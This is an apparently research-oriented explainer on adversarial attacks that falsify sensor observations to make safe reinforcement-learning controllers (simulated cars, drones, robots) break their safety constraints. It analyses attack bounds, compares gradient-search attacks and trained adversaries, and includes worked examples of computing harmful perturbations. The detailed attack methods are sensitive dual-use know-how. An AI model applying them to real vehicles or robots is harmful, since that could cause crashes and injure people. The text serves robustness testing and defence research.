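Lemma 2 states that the optimal policy of a tempting problem has an expected cost of exactly κ. The proof shows that any policy with a lower cost could get more reward by using the remaining room under the limit.

Take the policy that drives fast 10% of the time and suppose that it were optimal. Combine it with a tempting policy that always drives fast by tossing a biased coin at the start of each episode. The agent follows the fast policy for the whole episode with probability α and the cautious policy otherwise, where

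α = (κ − cost of cautious policy) / (cost of fast policy − cost of cautious policy)

= (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 1/6

The combined policy is feasible, with an expected cost of exactly 0.25, and its expected reward is 6.4 + (10 − 6.4)/6 = 7. This is higher than the cautious policy's expected reward, so the cautious policy was not optimal. The same construction works for any policy whose expected cost is below the limit.

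In a longer episode, the agent has to remember the result of the coin toss, so Liu and colleagues prove the lemma for a larger class of policies with this memory. The lemma could fail if the agent could not randomise. In the example, the agent would then have to drive either always fast or always slowly. It would choose slowly, which has a cost of zero and leaves the whole allowance of 0.25 unused.

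The enlargement is often unnecessary in theory. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that, under mild technical conditions, some optimal policies of a CMDP are stationary, meaning they choose each action from the present state alone, possibly at random. If the designer allows every stationary policy, remembering a coin toss doesn't help, and Lemma 2 holds without the enlargement. But a neural network of fixed size can represent only some of these policies.

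Liu and colleagues give a different argument that the enlarged class is usually unnecessary. In most environments, they say, the achievable pairs of reward and cost form a connected set, so some ordinary policy has a cost of exactly κ. This does not prove that the policy with that cost earns the most reward. Suppose a car must hold one steady speed, and its reward falls from 6 at zero cost to 5 at a cost of 0.25, then climbs to 10 at a cost of 1. If κ is 0.25, some speed has exactly that cost, but the best permitted speed is the one with zero cost.

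Lemma 2 and the constraint both concern the average over episodes, so a car whose mean cost is at the limit may not always travel close to the edge of its strip.

For an optimal policy, any increase in expected cost, however small, breaks the constraint. If the limit κ is zero, the same is true for every feasible policy, because costs are never negative. *AutoCost* (2023), a paper on training for zero violations, points out that meeting a zero limit in expectation is equivalent to being safe in every state.

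### How much slack trained policies have

Liu and colleagues set κ to 5 on all six of their tasks. Without an attack, their PPO-Lagrangian controllers had these mean costs:

| Task | Mean cost without attack | Share of the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 0% |
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 3% |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 26% |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 26% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 89% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 91% |

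Only the last two are close to the limit. Lemma 2 concerns discounted costs, which are even lower. Most of these controllers were therefore not optimal in the lemma's sense, and an attack had to add about 3.7 to 5 units of cost per episode to break the constraint.

Fan and colleagues attacked four controllers whose mean costs without an attack were between 0.0 and 0.7, below the allowance of five violations. With ε = 0.10 and gradients from the victim's own network, they raised these costs to between 68.8 and 267.1. That allowance is small in an episode of several hundred steps, because a single lasting change in behaviour can use it up within a few steps.

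An agent that incurs no cost, and so is far below its cost limit, can also be close to the physical limit. A car that always drives at 1.49 under a speed limit of 1.5 incurs no cost, but if it drove 1% faster, it would violate the limit at every step. The Run tasks reward speed, so training may well produce policies like this.

Other trained agents end up at the cost limit or above it. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost close to the threshold, but adjustments to the multiplier caused fluctuations that kept it from meeting the constraint consistently. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports results for a variant of PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated racing task with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent exceeded all three limits, with costs between 40.7 and 46.5, although each result comes from a single training run.

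According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), the way Lagrangian methods learn inherently makes policies swing above and below the limit during training. Whether a finished policy has any room below the limit can therefore depend on when training stopped.

### The effect of one false observation

The lemmas leave open how much a perturbation of a given size can raise the cost. Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues gives an upper bound for an attack on a single step, after which the policy continues undisturbed:

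added cost ≤ 2Lε · (p_s·C_m + γ·C_m / (1 − γ))

L measures how sharply the policy responds to its observations. Liu and colleagues assume that when an observation moves by a distance d, the action distribution changes by at most L·d. They measure this change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. In the driving example, moving from 25% fast driving to 60% is a change of 0.35. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, an attacker could raise fast driving from 25% to at most 30%, for a cost of 0.30. Reaching 60% with the same ε would require an L of at least 7.

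The expression in brackets is an upper bound on the harm that a bad action could do. Its first term, the product of C_m and p_s, bounds the immediate cost, where C_m is the largest cost of one step and p_s is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state from state s. The second term assumes that every later step also incurs the maximum cost.

The proof multiplies the change in each action's probability by the cost expected after that action. The absolute changes add up to at most 2Lε, and the bracketed term is an upper bound on the expected cost. The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because any probability the attack adds to dangerous actions must come from other actions, so it can add at most Lε. Costs are never negative, so lowering the probability of those other actions can't increase the expected cost.

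With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1, γ = 0.99 and p_s = 0.5, the bound is 9.95. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, so the bound ranges only from 9.9 at p_s = 0 to 10 at p_s = 1. Liu and colleagues conclude from the p_s term that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is sensible advice, but following it would barely lower the bound, which assumes the worst possible future from every state, even those far from danger.

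### The bound for a whole episode

Theorem 3 covers an attack on every step against a policy that was feasible beforehand:

C(π under attack) ≤ κ + 2Lε·C_m · (1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²) · (p_max + γ/(1 − γ))

Here p_max is the highest value of p_s in any state. The factor 2L·ε·C_m and the last bracket together repeat the one-step bound, and the middle bracket extends it to the whole episode. The first term in the middle bracket adds up the discounted one-step harm over all steps. The second term corrects for the fact that an attacked car soon reaches states it would not otherwise have visited. This correction grows with the square of the perturbation because it contains Lε, which is multiplied by the Lε in 2L·ε·C_m.

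With the same numbers as before, the calculation is:

- 2L·ε·C_m = 0.1
- The middle bracket is 100 + 1,980 = 2,080.
- The last bracket is 0.5 + 99 = 99.5.
- The added cost is at most 0.1 × 2,080 × 99.5 ≈ 20,700.

The largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which a car would reach if it violated its constraint at every step forever. The bound is more than 200 times this, so it doesn't rule out any possible cost.

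Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added term vanishes when ε or L is zero. Achiam and colleagues similarly call the result the proof relies on tight because it becomes exact when the two policies are identical. Neither use of "tight" means that the bound is close to the damage an actual attack causes.

The bound is informative only for very small perturbations or very smooth policies. If κ is zero and the other values stay the same, the bound drops below 100 only when Lε is less than about 0.0025. With ε = 0.05, L would have to be below 0.05. Liu and colleagues used normally distributed actions, for which a total variation of 0.0025 corresponds to moving the mean by about 0.6% of the actions' standard deviation. With their discount factor of 0.995, their limit of 5 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the threshold for Lε falls to about 0.0012.

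The bound also measures changes in policy by total variation, which can treat a physically trivial change in steering as a complete change of policy. If a controller outputs one exact steering angle for each state, two angles that differ by a thousandth of a degree have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum. No finite L describes such a controller unless its output never changes between neighbouring states.

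### Why the bound is so large

Much of the excess comes from the method of proof. Liu and colleagues use an inequality that Achiam and colleagues derived to limit how much a policy's cost can rise during one training update. The inequality relies on the states that the old policy visits, so it needs a correction for the different states that the new policy visits. Achiam and colleagues found that such corrections become large when the discount factor is close to 1. Their guaranteed update would have allowed only very small steps, so they trained with an approximation.

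The correction is unnecessary for an attack, because Achiam and colleagues also quote an exact formula for the difference between two policies, based on the states that the new policy visits. The one-step bound of 9.95 holds in every state the attack can take the car to, so adding it up over the discounted episode gives 9.95 × 100 = 995.

An earlier result gives almost the same figure. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) bounded the reward an agent can lose to false observations. Their bound is proportional to the largest change in the action distribution, without the squared term. Applied to cost with the same numbers, it comes to about 990. Zhang and colleagues used the bound mainly to justify penalizing changes in the policy's output during training, and the exact number matters less for that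 purpose.

A more direct argument brings the figure below the possible maximum. Imagine an undisturbed car and an attacked car that start together. If the attack changes the action distribution by at most Lε = 0.05, the two cars can draw the same action with a probability of at least 95% at each step, and their costs are equal until they first differ. Even if the attacked car violates the constraint at every step from then on and the other car never does, the added cost is at most

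C_m · Lε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γLε)) ≈ 84

| Method, with L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1, γ = 0.99 and p = 0.5 | Largest added cost |
|---|---:|
| Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues | 20,700 |
| One-step bound with the exact formula | 995 |
| Zhang and colleagues, applied to cost | 990 |
| Comparison of two cars that start together | 84 |
| Discounted cost of a violation at every step | 100 |

Even the figure of 84 offers little reassurance. In the worst case, a 5% change in the action distribution at each step is enough to make almost the whole episode unsafe, because one wrong action could lead to a state the agent cannot leave. Real tasks usually allow some recovery, as when a car that leaves its strip steers back in, but none of these formulas accounts for it. They also need a value for L, which Liu and colleagues do not give for the controllers they attacked.

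Under these bounds, the possible damage grows with the size of the false reading, how sharply the policy responds to it, and how long one mistake can have consequences. With several agents, it also grows with the number under attack, and in the one-step bound of Zhu and colleagues it grows with the square of that number.

To get a usable figure, a designer can estimate the worst case instead of deriving it. *TCRL* (2026) trains a second critic to predict the cost under the most harmful perturbation within the budget, then applies the cost limit to that prediction. The prediction reflects the task's dynamics, including any chance of recovery, but it is learned, so it can be too low and doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within its limit.

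## How does an attacker with full access compute false observations?

The bounds on an attack's damage cover every perturbation within the budget, but a tester measuring the damage to a real controller has to choose one perturbation at each control step. There are too many to try them all. Even an observation of ten numbers, with only three settings for each, has 59,049 combinations. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of choosing the perturbation. Random noise needs no knowledge of the victim, while the other four use its network, its critics or both.

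### Random noise and action disruption

The random attack adds uniform noise of up to ε to each coordinate. The MAD attack, which Zhang and colleagues developed for ordinary reinforcement learning, has this objective:

maximise D_KL[π(· | o + δ) ‖ π(· | o)] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The victims in this experiment draw their actions from a normal distribution. The network computes the mean μ from the observation, while the standard deviation σ is the same for every observation. For such a policy, the divergence reduces to

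Σ (μᵢ(o + δ) − μᵢ(o))² / (2σᵢ²)

where i runs over the parts of the action, such as speed and steering. Because of the square, the direction of the change makes no difference. If a car near the edge of its strip is about to drive straight on, an error that turns it ten degrees outwards scores the same as one that turns it ten degrees inwards.

The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the true observation, so its gradient there is also zero, and a plain gradient search starting at that point would never move. For MAD, Liu and colleagues add random noise to every step of the search, which moves it away from the starting point.

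Adaptive MAD (AMAD) uses the same objective but attacks only in the 10% of states in a batch with the highest predicted cost. Because this threshold is relative, AMAD selects 10% of the states even if none is dangerous.

### Searching for cost or reward

The ideal MC attack is the rule for choosing perturbations that gives the highest expected cumulative cost over the whole episode. Liu and colleagues prove that such a rule exists and needs no randomness. They treat the attacker as an agent in its own right, whose actions are the false observations, and apply the standard theory of reinforcement learning to it. Finding the rule would require a second round of training, however, so their experiments use a shortcut based on the victim's cost critic:

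MC: maximise the average of Q_c(s, a) over a ~ π(· | o + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The MR attack, which tries to turn the victim into a tempting policy, is identical except that it uses the reward critic, Q_r.

The critic receives the true state s, and the false observation affects only the action, as in the simulator. If the critic also received the false observation, the search could raise the critic's prediction just by making the car appear to be somewhere dangerous. Liu and colleagues also found the search more stable this way, because a critic can be unreliable on states it was not trained on.

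PPO-Lagrangian does not need critics of this kind to train a policy, so the researchers trained them specially. Full access in this experiment therefore includes components that a deployed controller might not contain. An attacker with a copy of the policy and a simulator could also train these critics.

### Projected gradient search

Both attacks look for the perturbation by repeating one update:

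o_{k+1} = Proj[o_k + η · ∇Q(s, π(o_k))]

Here o_k is the false observation after k steps, η is the step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to o_k, and Proj returns the result to the permitted box. Liu and colleagues print the update with a minus sign, but raising the critic's prediction requires a plus.

The gradient combines the slope of the critic with respect to the action and the slope of the policy with respect to the observation. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a car is at x = 5.90, the edge of its strip is at 6, the budget is 0.05, and the attacker can change only the position reading.

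1. **Slope of the critic.** The predicted cost rises by 3 for each unit of outward steering.
2. **Slope of the policy.** Outward steering falls by 2 for each unit added to the position reading, because the victim turns inwards more strongly when it appears closer to the edge.
3. **Combined slope.** The product is 3 × (−2) = −6, so the attacker has to lower the reading to raise the predicted cost.
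4. **Step.** With η = 0.005, the reading changes by 0.005 × (−6) = −0.03, from 5.90 to 5.87.
5. **Projection.** Another step of the same size gives 5.84. The permitted range is 5.85 to 5.95, so the projection sets the reading to 5.85.

The final error of 0.05 shifts the steering outwards by 0.1 and raises the predicted cost by 0.3. With more coordinates, the same calculation gives a slope for each, and the search changes them all at once. The search stops early if the observation and the critic's prediction have both almost stopped changing.

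The method fails if the critic predicts the same cost for every action within reach, because the combined slope is then zero and the search stays at the true observation.

### The 2023 comparison

Liu and colleagues attacked undefended PPO-Lagrangian controllers on six robot tasks, with five training runs per task and 50 test episodes per controller under each attack. The mean cumulative costs, against a limit of 5, were:

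| Task | No attack | Random | MAD | AMAD | MC | MR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Run | 0.16 | 16.66 | 0.04 | 3.70 | 184.04 | 184.08 |
| Drone-Run | 0.00 | 20.53 | 48.30 | 1.76 | 79.00 | 78.82 |
| Ant-Run | 1.30 | 2.24 | 7.13 | 2.53 | 65.56 | 120.68 |
| Car-Circle | 1.32 | 29.56 | 4.91 | 21.85 | 38.56 | 89.23 |
| Drone-Circle | 4.55 | 14.26 | 42.04 | 29.04 | 24.14 | 20.01 |
| Ant-Circle | 4.47 | 4.86 | 4.90 | 5.26 | 67.43 | 80.59 |

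MC and MR both raised the mean cost to at least four times the limit on all six tasks. They were the two most damaging attacks on every task except Drone-Circle, where both MAD and AMAD caused more violations.

The mean rewards in the same episodes were:

| Task | No attack | MC | MR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 625 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 340 | 359 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 693 | 714 |
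| Car-Circle | 447 | 248 | 296 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 153 | 122 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 186 | 232 |

### Why MAD often leaves the cost low

Under MAD, whose objective ignores safety, the mean cost stayed below the limit on three of the six tasks. On Car-Run the cost was lower than without an attack, probably because a disrupted car drives more slowly. Videos on the project page of Liu and colleagues show the Car-Circle controller performing badly under MAD while staying inside its strip. When they increased the attack budget, the cost generally rose steadily under the other attacks but not under MAD.

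Disruption was more dangerous for the drones, with mean costs of 48.30 and 42.04. A four-rotor drone has to correct its balance constantly, which may leave it few harmless ways to act differently.

AMAD did more damage than MAD on Car-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, but less on the other three tasks, so the costs do not consistently support the project page's description of AMAD as similar to MAD or better. On Drone-Run, AMAD's cost was 1.76, far below MAD's 48.30 and random noise's 20.53. Perhaps an attack has to disturb the drone for many steps before the drone violates a constraint, in which case an attack confined to the riskiest states would start too late.

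### The cost ceiling on the Run tasks

On Car-Run, the results of MC and MR differ by 0.04, and their standard deviations across all episodes are only 0.67 and 0.46. On Drone-Run, the standard deviation under MC is zero, so essentially every episode had a cost of 79. Such uniform results suggest that the attacks had reached the highest cost the task allows.

The episode lengths of 200 and 100 steps support this, since the attacked robots broke a rule in about 92% and 79% of their steps. They may have needed the remaining 16 and 21 steps to accelerate past the speed limit. Other attacks on Car-Run produced about the same cost. Liu and colleagues tried three weighted mixtures of MC and MR, which had mean costs between 183.95 and 184.22. A second set of victims, trained on noisy observations, had costs of 183.78 and 183.88 under the two attacks.

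The ceiling probably applies only to speeding. A step that breaks both Run rules has a cost of 2, so an attack that made the car break both at once could exceed 200 on Car-Run. The attacked cars most likely sped while staying inside the corridor.

The two attacks also have nearly the same goal on this task, since driving faster increases both reward and cost. This would explain why the rewards also match (624.9 and 625.1). On Drone-Run, the costs are almost the same but the rewards are 340 and 359, so the drones behaved differently in ways that the cost doesn't measure. Neither task can show which attack is stronger.

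### Why MR can cause more violations than MC

A perfect MC attack would, by definition, cause at least as much expected cost as any other attack with the same budget. MR caused more cost than MC on Ant-Run, Car-Circle and Ant-Circle, so the practical MC attack did not find the maximum there. On Car-Circle, MC caused less than half as much cost as MR.

One cause is that the cost critic's predictions assume accurate observations from the next step onwards, but the attack falsifies those observations too. The critic therefore underestimates the cost of actions that are harmless alone but dangerous in a series.

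For example, a car might be in the middle of its strip, at the edge or outside. It earns a reward of 1, 2 or 3 per step in these positions, respectively, and each step outside also incurs a cost of 1. With true observations, the victim always steers towards the middle, but a false observation can make it move one position outwards, or stay outside if it is already there.

- **MC attack.** If the car moves from the middle to the edge, the undisturbed victim would steer straight back, so the predicted cost is zero. The predicted cost of staying in the middle is also zero. The search has no slope to follow, the car stays in the middle, and the episode ends with a cost of zero.
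- **MR attack.** Moving to the edge earns more reward at once, so the search chooses it. At the next step, moving outside earns more again. In a 300-step episode, the car spends 299 steps outside.

The reward critic has the same short horizon, but each small step towards danger increases the reward immediately. On Car-Circle, the reward also rises as the car moves out towards the circle, long before the car crosses the edge of the strip.

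Liu and colleagues do not account for this limitation in their proofs. They show that no attack within the budget can cause more cost than the ideal MC attack, but their proof uses the formula for the practical attack, with the critic of the undisturbed victim. Equating the two attacks would be valid only if that critic predicted costs under continued attack. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the attack used in the experiments.

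Errors in the critic are another possible cause. A trained Car-Circle controller breaks its constraint in only about 0.4% of steps, so a cost critic has few recent violations to learn from, whereas every step provides information about reward. Liu and colleagues suggest that the results depend heavily on how accurate the two critics are. In their mixture test on Car-Circle, an objective with three parts MC to one part MR produced a mean cost of 84.68, compared with 38.56 for MC alone. The other two mixtures produced 78.25 and 75.22, and the researchers saw no clear trend. Reward values on this task are much larger than cost values, so even a small share of the reward critic may have dominated the search.

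### When MR lowers the reward

Liu and colleagues present MR as an attack that causes violations while maintaining the reward, and it did so on four of the six tasks. On the other two, the reward fell by a third (Car-Circle) and from 707 to 122 (Drone-Circle). An operator who monitored the drone's progress would notice such an attack. MC raised the reward only on Car-Run, but it lowered the reward by less than 2% on three other tasks.

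The fall in reward on Drone-Circle also shows that MR's reward critic was inaccurate in the states the attacked drone reached, or that its search failed to find the best perturbation. With an exact critic and an exact search, MR could never lower the expected discounted reward. The attacker can always leave the observation unchanged, so in every state it could choose an action that the critic of the old policy rates at least as high as the original one. By the policy improvement theorem, such choices cannot lower the expected discounted reward. Discounting can hardly explain the discrepancy, since with γ = 0.995 the last of 300 steps still keeps 22% of its weight, while the attack removed 83% of the reward.

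The same theorem applies to MC. An exact version could be short-sighted, but it could not reduce the expected discounted cost.

### Attacks on other safe RL algorithms

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues tested controllers trained with three other algorithms on the two simpler car tasks. FOCOPS, like PPO, is an on-policy method, meaning it improves the policy using data from the policy's current version. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO are off-policy methods, which also learn from stored data. The table gives mean costs for no attack, MC and MR, in that order. The SAC-Lagrangian results are for the version with the most random behaviour.

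| Victim | Car-Circle | Car-Run |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.32 / 38.56 / 89.23 | 0.16 / 184.04 / 184.08 |
| FOCOPS | 0.00 / 31.25 / 48.88 | 0.00 / 27.00 / 25.10 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 1.04 / 112.53 / 43.52 | 0.32 / 167.77 / 158.71 |
| CVPO | 0.02 / 98.03 / 51.52 | 0.02 / 23.18 / 14.42 |

Every controller in the table exceeded the limit of 5 under both attacks. Liu and colleagues also tested four settings for how strongly SAC-Lagrangian encourages random actions, and found that more randomness did not protect it.

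Which attack causes more cost depends on the victim's algorithm. MC caused more cost than MR in all eight combinations of task and setting for SAC-Lagrangian, and on both tasks for CVPO. Critic accuracy is a likelier explanation for this difference than the critics' short-sightedness, which affects every victim. SAC-Lagrangian and CVPO use these critics to improve the policy, so a policy that performs well was probably trained with fairly accurate critics. For PPO-Lagrangian, the critics were used only for the attacks.

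The damage on Car-Run may also depend on how fast the victim normally drives. Without an attack, the PPO-Lagrangian controllers and the SAC-Lagrangian version in the table had the highest rewards, at 561 and 545, and under MC they had by far the highest costs. The other controllers earned between 435 and 530, and their costs under MC were between 23 and 90.

### Later tests of the same attacks

In work published in 2026, Fan and colleagues confirmed that MC and MR can do severe damage and that neither reliably finds the worst case. They ran the released versions of both against controllers from Liu's group and a MetaDrive controller. Their own attack, which had no access to the victim's network or critics, caused more violations than both in 7 of 15 combinations of environment and budget, including all three on MetaDrive. They ran the MC and MR searches for fewer iterations than Liu and colleagues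 did, which may explain part of the gap.

The tests on their physical robot provide direct evidence of a missing slope. The victim had no critic that rated actions, so the attack used one that rates states. This critic's predictions barely changed within the budget of ε = 0.1, and following its gradient mainly reduced the throttle. The robot left the track in 3 of 10 segments under this attack, and in all 5 segments under a version of MAD that used the victim's own gradients. The training constraint concerned only speed, so a cost critic trained on it was unlikely to assign a high cost to steering off the track.

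*TCRL* repeated the random, MAD and MC attacks on newly trained PPO-Lagrangian controllers, with ten random seeds. MAD again had almost no effect on the cars, with mean costs of 0.22 on Car-Run and 0.38 on Car-Circle, while MC reached 282 and 25.58. For a ball-shaped robot on the Run task, however, MAD caused a higher mean cost than MC, 48.98 against 10.59, and an attack that coordinates its perturbations over time caused 241.54. That attack was much weaker than MC on both car tasks, with mean costs of 30.78 and 2.72, so it is not a general replacement for MC.

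Zhu and colleagues found that when several agents work together, whether MC or MR causes a higher cost also depends on the task. On a simulated hand-manipulation task, MC caused a higher cost in 10 of 12 combinations of training algorithm and number of compromised agents, but MR kept the reward above its normal level in all 12. On a running task, MR caused a higher cost.

A test that uses only one of these attacks can therefore badly understate the danger. A tester should run all five on each controller and treat the highest cost as a minimum estimate of what an attacker with full access could cause.

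## How is an adversary trained to cause violations?

The MC attack can miss violations that require several false observations, because its cost critic estimates future costs as if the victim will see the true state from the next step onwards. An attacker can avoid this assumption by training an adversary policy, which attacks the victim over thousands of simulated episodes and learns from the resulting costs. Liu and colleagues proved that an ideal policy of this kind exists but did not train one. Other researchers had already trained adversaries to lower a victim's reward, and since 2025 researchers have published work on adversaries trained to cause collisions and other violations.

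### The attacker's decision problem

From the attacker's side, a frozen victim is part of the environment. It turns observations into actions by a fixed rule, just as the simulator turns actions into next states. The attacker therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process:

- **State:** the true state s.
- **Action:** the perturbation δ, within the budget ε.
- **Transition:** P̂(s′ | s, δ) = Σₐ π(a | o + δ) · P(s′ | s, a).
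- **Reward:** the safety cost of the step.

The sum combines the probability that the victim takes each action after seeing o + δ with the probability that this action leads to s′. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this reduction for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the attacker earns the negative of the victim's reward. A safety attack can use the same reduction by changing only the attacker's reward.

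The victim must choose its action from the current observation alone. If it had a memory, earlier false observations would also affect its behaviour, so the attacker's state would have to include that memory. The victim must also not learn during the attack, because that would keep changing the transition probabilities.

Take the car from the earlier example, which can be in the middle of its strip, at the edge or outside, and which a false observation can push one position outwards. The MC attack left it in the middle, but a trained adversary estimates the cost under continued attack. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an endless episode, the best attack achieves these discounted costs:

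- Outside, the car incurs a cost of 1 at every step: 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100.
- At the edge, a push takes the car outside: 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.
- In the middle, a push takes the car to the edge: 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.
- In the middle, waiting one step before the first push gives 0 + 0.99 × 99 = 98.01.

Pushing at once has the highest value, so the adversary learns to do it even though the first push causes no violation.

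The training loop of Zhang and colleagues, with cost in place of lost reward, works as follows:

1. The adversary's network reads the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget.
2. The victim acts on the false observation, and the simulator returns the next state and the cost.
3. The program stores the state, the perturbation, the cost and the next state.
4. After a batch of such steps, PPO or another standard algorithm updates the adversary and leaves the victim unchanged.

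The loop never uses the victim's gradients. The attacker only has to run the victim and observe what happens.

### The expense of training

The adversary cannot learn which perturbations are dangerous until it has caused some violations. In the example, a violation takes only two pushes, so random perturbations will soon cause one. If it took twenty pushes in a row, and the untrained adversary had even odds of pushing at each step, about one attempt in a million would succeed. All the others would return the same reward of zero.

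Training also requires a simulator, or a copy of the system that can fail repeatedly. The adversary learns the weaknesses of one victim, so a tester with several controllers would normally train a separate adversary for each. Zhang and colleagues tuned their attacks heavily, using hundreds of adversaries against a single victim in their full set of tests, and reported the victim's lowest reward against any of them. This is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but it means a trained adversary takes much more computation than a gradient search, which needs no training if the victim's network and critics are available.

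The attack requires less computation once training ends. An adversary that outputs the perturbation directly needs one pass through its network per control step, whereas the searches described earlier used between 25 and 200 gradient steps.

### Adversaries in ordinary reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues first tested the reduction on a small grid, where a robot had to reach a target and avoid traps. The robot's policy was an exact table with no neural network. The adversary repeatedly sent the robot into a trap by shifting its observed position one cell. Smoother neural networks therefore cannot remove the whole problem, because even the best policy for accurate observations may fail when the observations are slightly wrong.

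On simulated walking robots, trained adversaries caused failures that step-by-step attacks had missed. With ε = 0.15, the reward of a four-legged robot fell from 5,687 to 1,759 under MAD and to 268 under the strongest earlier attack. The trained adversary lowered it to −872 by making the robot walk away from its goal.

An adversary that outputs perturbations directly has to choose a number for every coordinate of the observation, which is hard when the observation is an image. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) divides the task between two components. A trained "director" chooses how the victim's action should change, and an "actor", which needs no training, searches for a false observation that produces that change as far as the budget allows. The director therefore learns in the space of actions, which is usually much smaller than the space of observations.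 However, the attacker needs access to the victim's network.

The difference was largest on video games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the victim normally scored 21. After the same number of training steps, the direct adversary had reduced the score only to 20, and the director and actor to −21. Their budget was 0.0002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so it could not contain this perturbation. The result is therefore evidence about the network more than about a practical attack on a camera.

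Sun and colleagues prove that their method finds the strongest attack if both components solve their problems exactly. The proof doesn't depend on the quantity being reward, so it would also apply to safety cost. In practice, training can fall short of the strongest attack. On the four-legged robot, the method lowered the reward to −2,580, compared with −872 for the direct adversary, but on a two-legged runner the direct adversary lowered it further, to −660, compared with −356 for the method.

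The attack experiments in both 2021 papers measured only reward, and a low reward does not necessarily mean that an agent is unsafe. For example, a robot that walks backwards earns a negative reward, but whether it is unsafe depends on what is behind it.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024, published at ICLR 2026), Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma trained an adversary to make the victim adopt a chosen behaviour rather than lose reward. The attacker supplies demonstrations of that behaviour, and the adversary learns perturbations that make the victim imitate them. If the demonstrations showed a car leaving its lane, this would be a safety attack. According to Fan and colleagues, the method does not need the victim's gradients, but the victim has to take part in the adversary's training.

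### An adversary rewarded only for collisions

Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an observation adversary to make a simulated car crash. The victim agent controls the car's acceleration as it turns left across oncoming traffic. It observes the car's speed and heading, along with the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The adversary receives a reward of 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise.

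An adversary trained to lower the victim's reward could do better by stopping the car than by crashing it. At each step, the victim earns its speed divided by the maximum speed of 15 m/s, and a collision subtracts 1. Without an attack, it drives at about 13.1 m/s and earns about 0.87 per step. If it stands still for a full 30-step episode, it loses about 26 points. If a collision ends the episode at step 15, it loses about 13 points from the remaining steps and 1 from the penalty, or about 14 in total.

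Like Sun and colleagues' director, the adversary chooses a target action, here an acceleration. A 50-step gradient search through the victim's network then looks for a false observation that brings the victim's action as close to the target as the budget allows. The adversary's reward depends on the victim's actual action, so it can learn which targets are achievable. The published update formula should subtract the gradient of the distance to the target, but it adds it, which would move the victim's action away from the target.

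The results for a victim trained with SAC-Lagrangian were:

| Budget ε | Collision rate | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 0% | 13.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.40% | 13.11 |
| 0.03 | 83.25% | 13.56 |
| 0.05 | 92.33% | 12.33 |

At ε = 0.03, the car drove slightly faster than normal, so an operator who monitored only its speed would have had little warning.

The researchers attribute the attack's strength to planning. In one episode they examined, the undefended victims crashed around steps 15 to 20, after many small changes in acceleration that had no immediate effect. This fits their explanation but does not prove it. They also tested a step-by-step gradient attack and random noise, but measured only how much the action changed, not how often the car crashed. These tests therefore cannot show how many of the collisions required planning.

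The adversary also seems to have missed some attacks. A victim that Fan, Wei and colleagues trained to resist attacks crashed in 25.5% of episodes with a perturbation budget of ε = 0.03, but in only 12.83% with ε = 0.05. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does, so if the same victim was tested at both budgets, the adversary with the larger one failed to find attacks that were available to it.

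### How the Safety Violation Attack works

In the Safety Violation Attack of Jiang and colleagues, the attacker also chooses a harmful target action and then searches for an observation that makes the victim take it. The attacker knows the victim's formal safety specification, so it can calculate the safety margin of any state.

In the white-box version, the attacker knows the system's transition function and the victim's policy. Each control step has three stages:

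1. The attacker calculates which action would leave the true next state with the smallest safety margin. This becomes the target action.
2. Starting from the true observation, the attacker computes the victim's action and its distance from the target.
3. The attacker changes each coordinate by a small fixed amount in the direction that reduces this distance, returns the result to the permitted set, and repeats the process.

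Unlike the search in the MAD attack, this search normally starts with a nonzero gradient, because the victim's current action differs from the target. If no permitted observation would make the victim take the target action, the search can at best find the closest action available.

Jiang and colleagues train an adversary when the attacker does not know the transition function and so cannot calculate the next state. Their white-box version does not use a trained adversary. To train one, they reverse the victim's safety specification, so if the victim must always avoid hazards, the adversary must eventually enter one. They train the adversary on this reversed goal with PPO, and the action it would choose in each state becomes the target.

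If the attacker does not know the victim's policy, it uses a surrogate policy trained with another algorithm, SAC, in the gradient search. The attack has two grey-box versions, in which the attacker lacks one of two components, and a black-box version, in which it lacks both.

The definition of the adversary leaves out the budget and the victim's response, so it describes a driver that seeks out hazards with full control of the vehicle. Such a driver might choose a sharp turn of 30 degrees when the attacker can shift the victim's steering by only 2 degrees. A small increase in speed might be both achievable and more dangerous. The collision adversary of Fan, Wei and colleagues could learn this from experience, because each of its targets is tried on the victim during training.

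### Violation rates at each level of access

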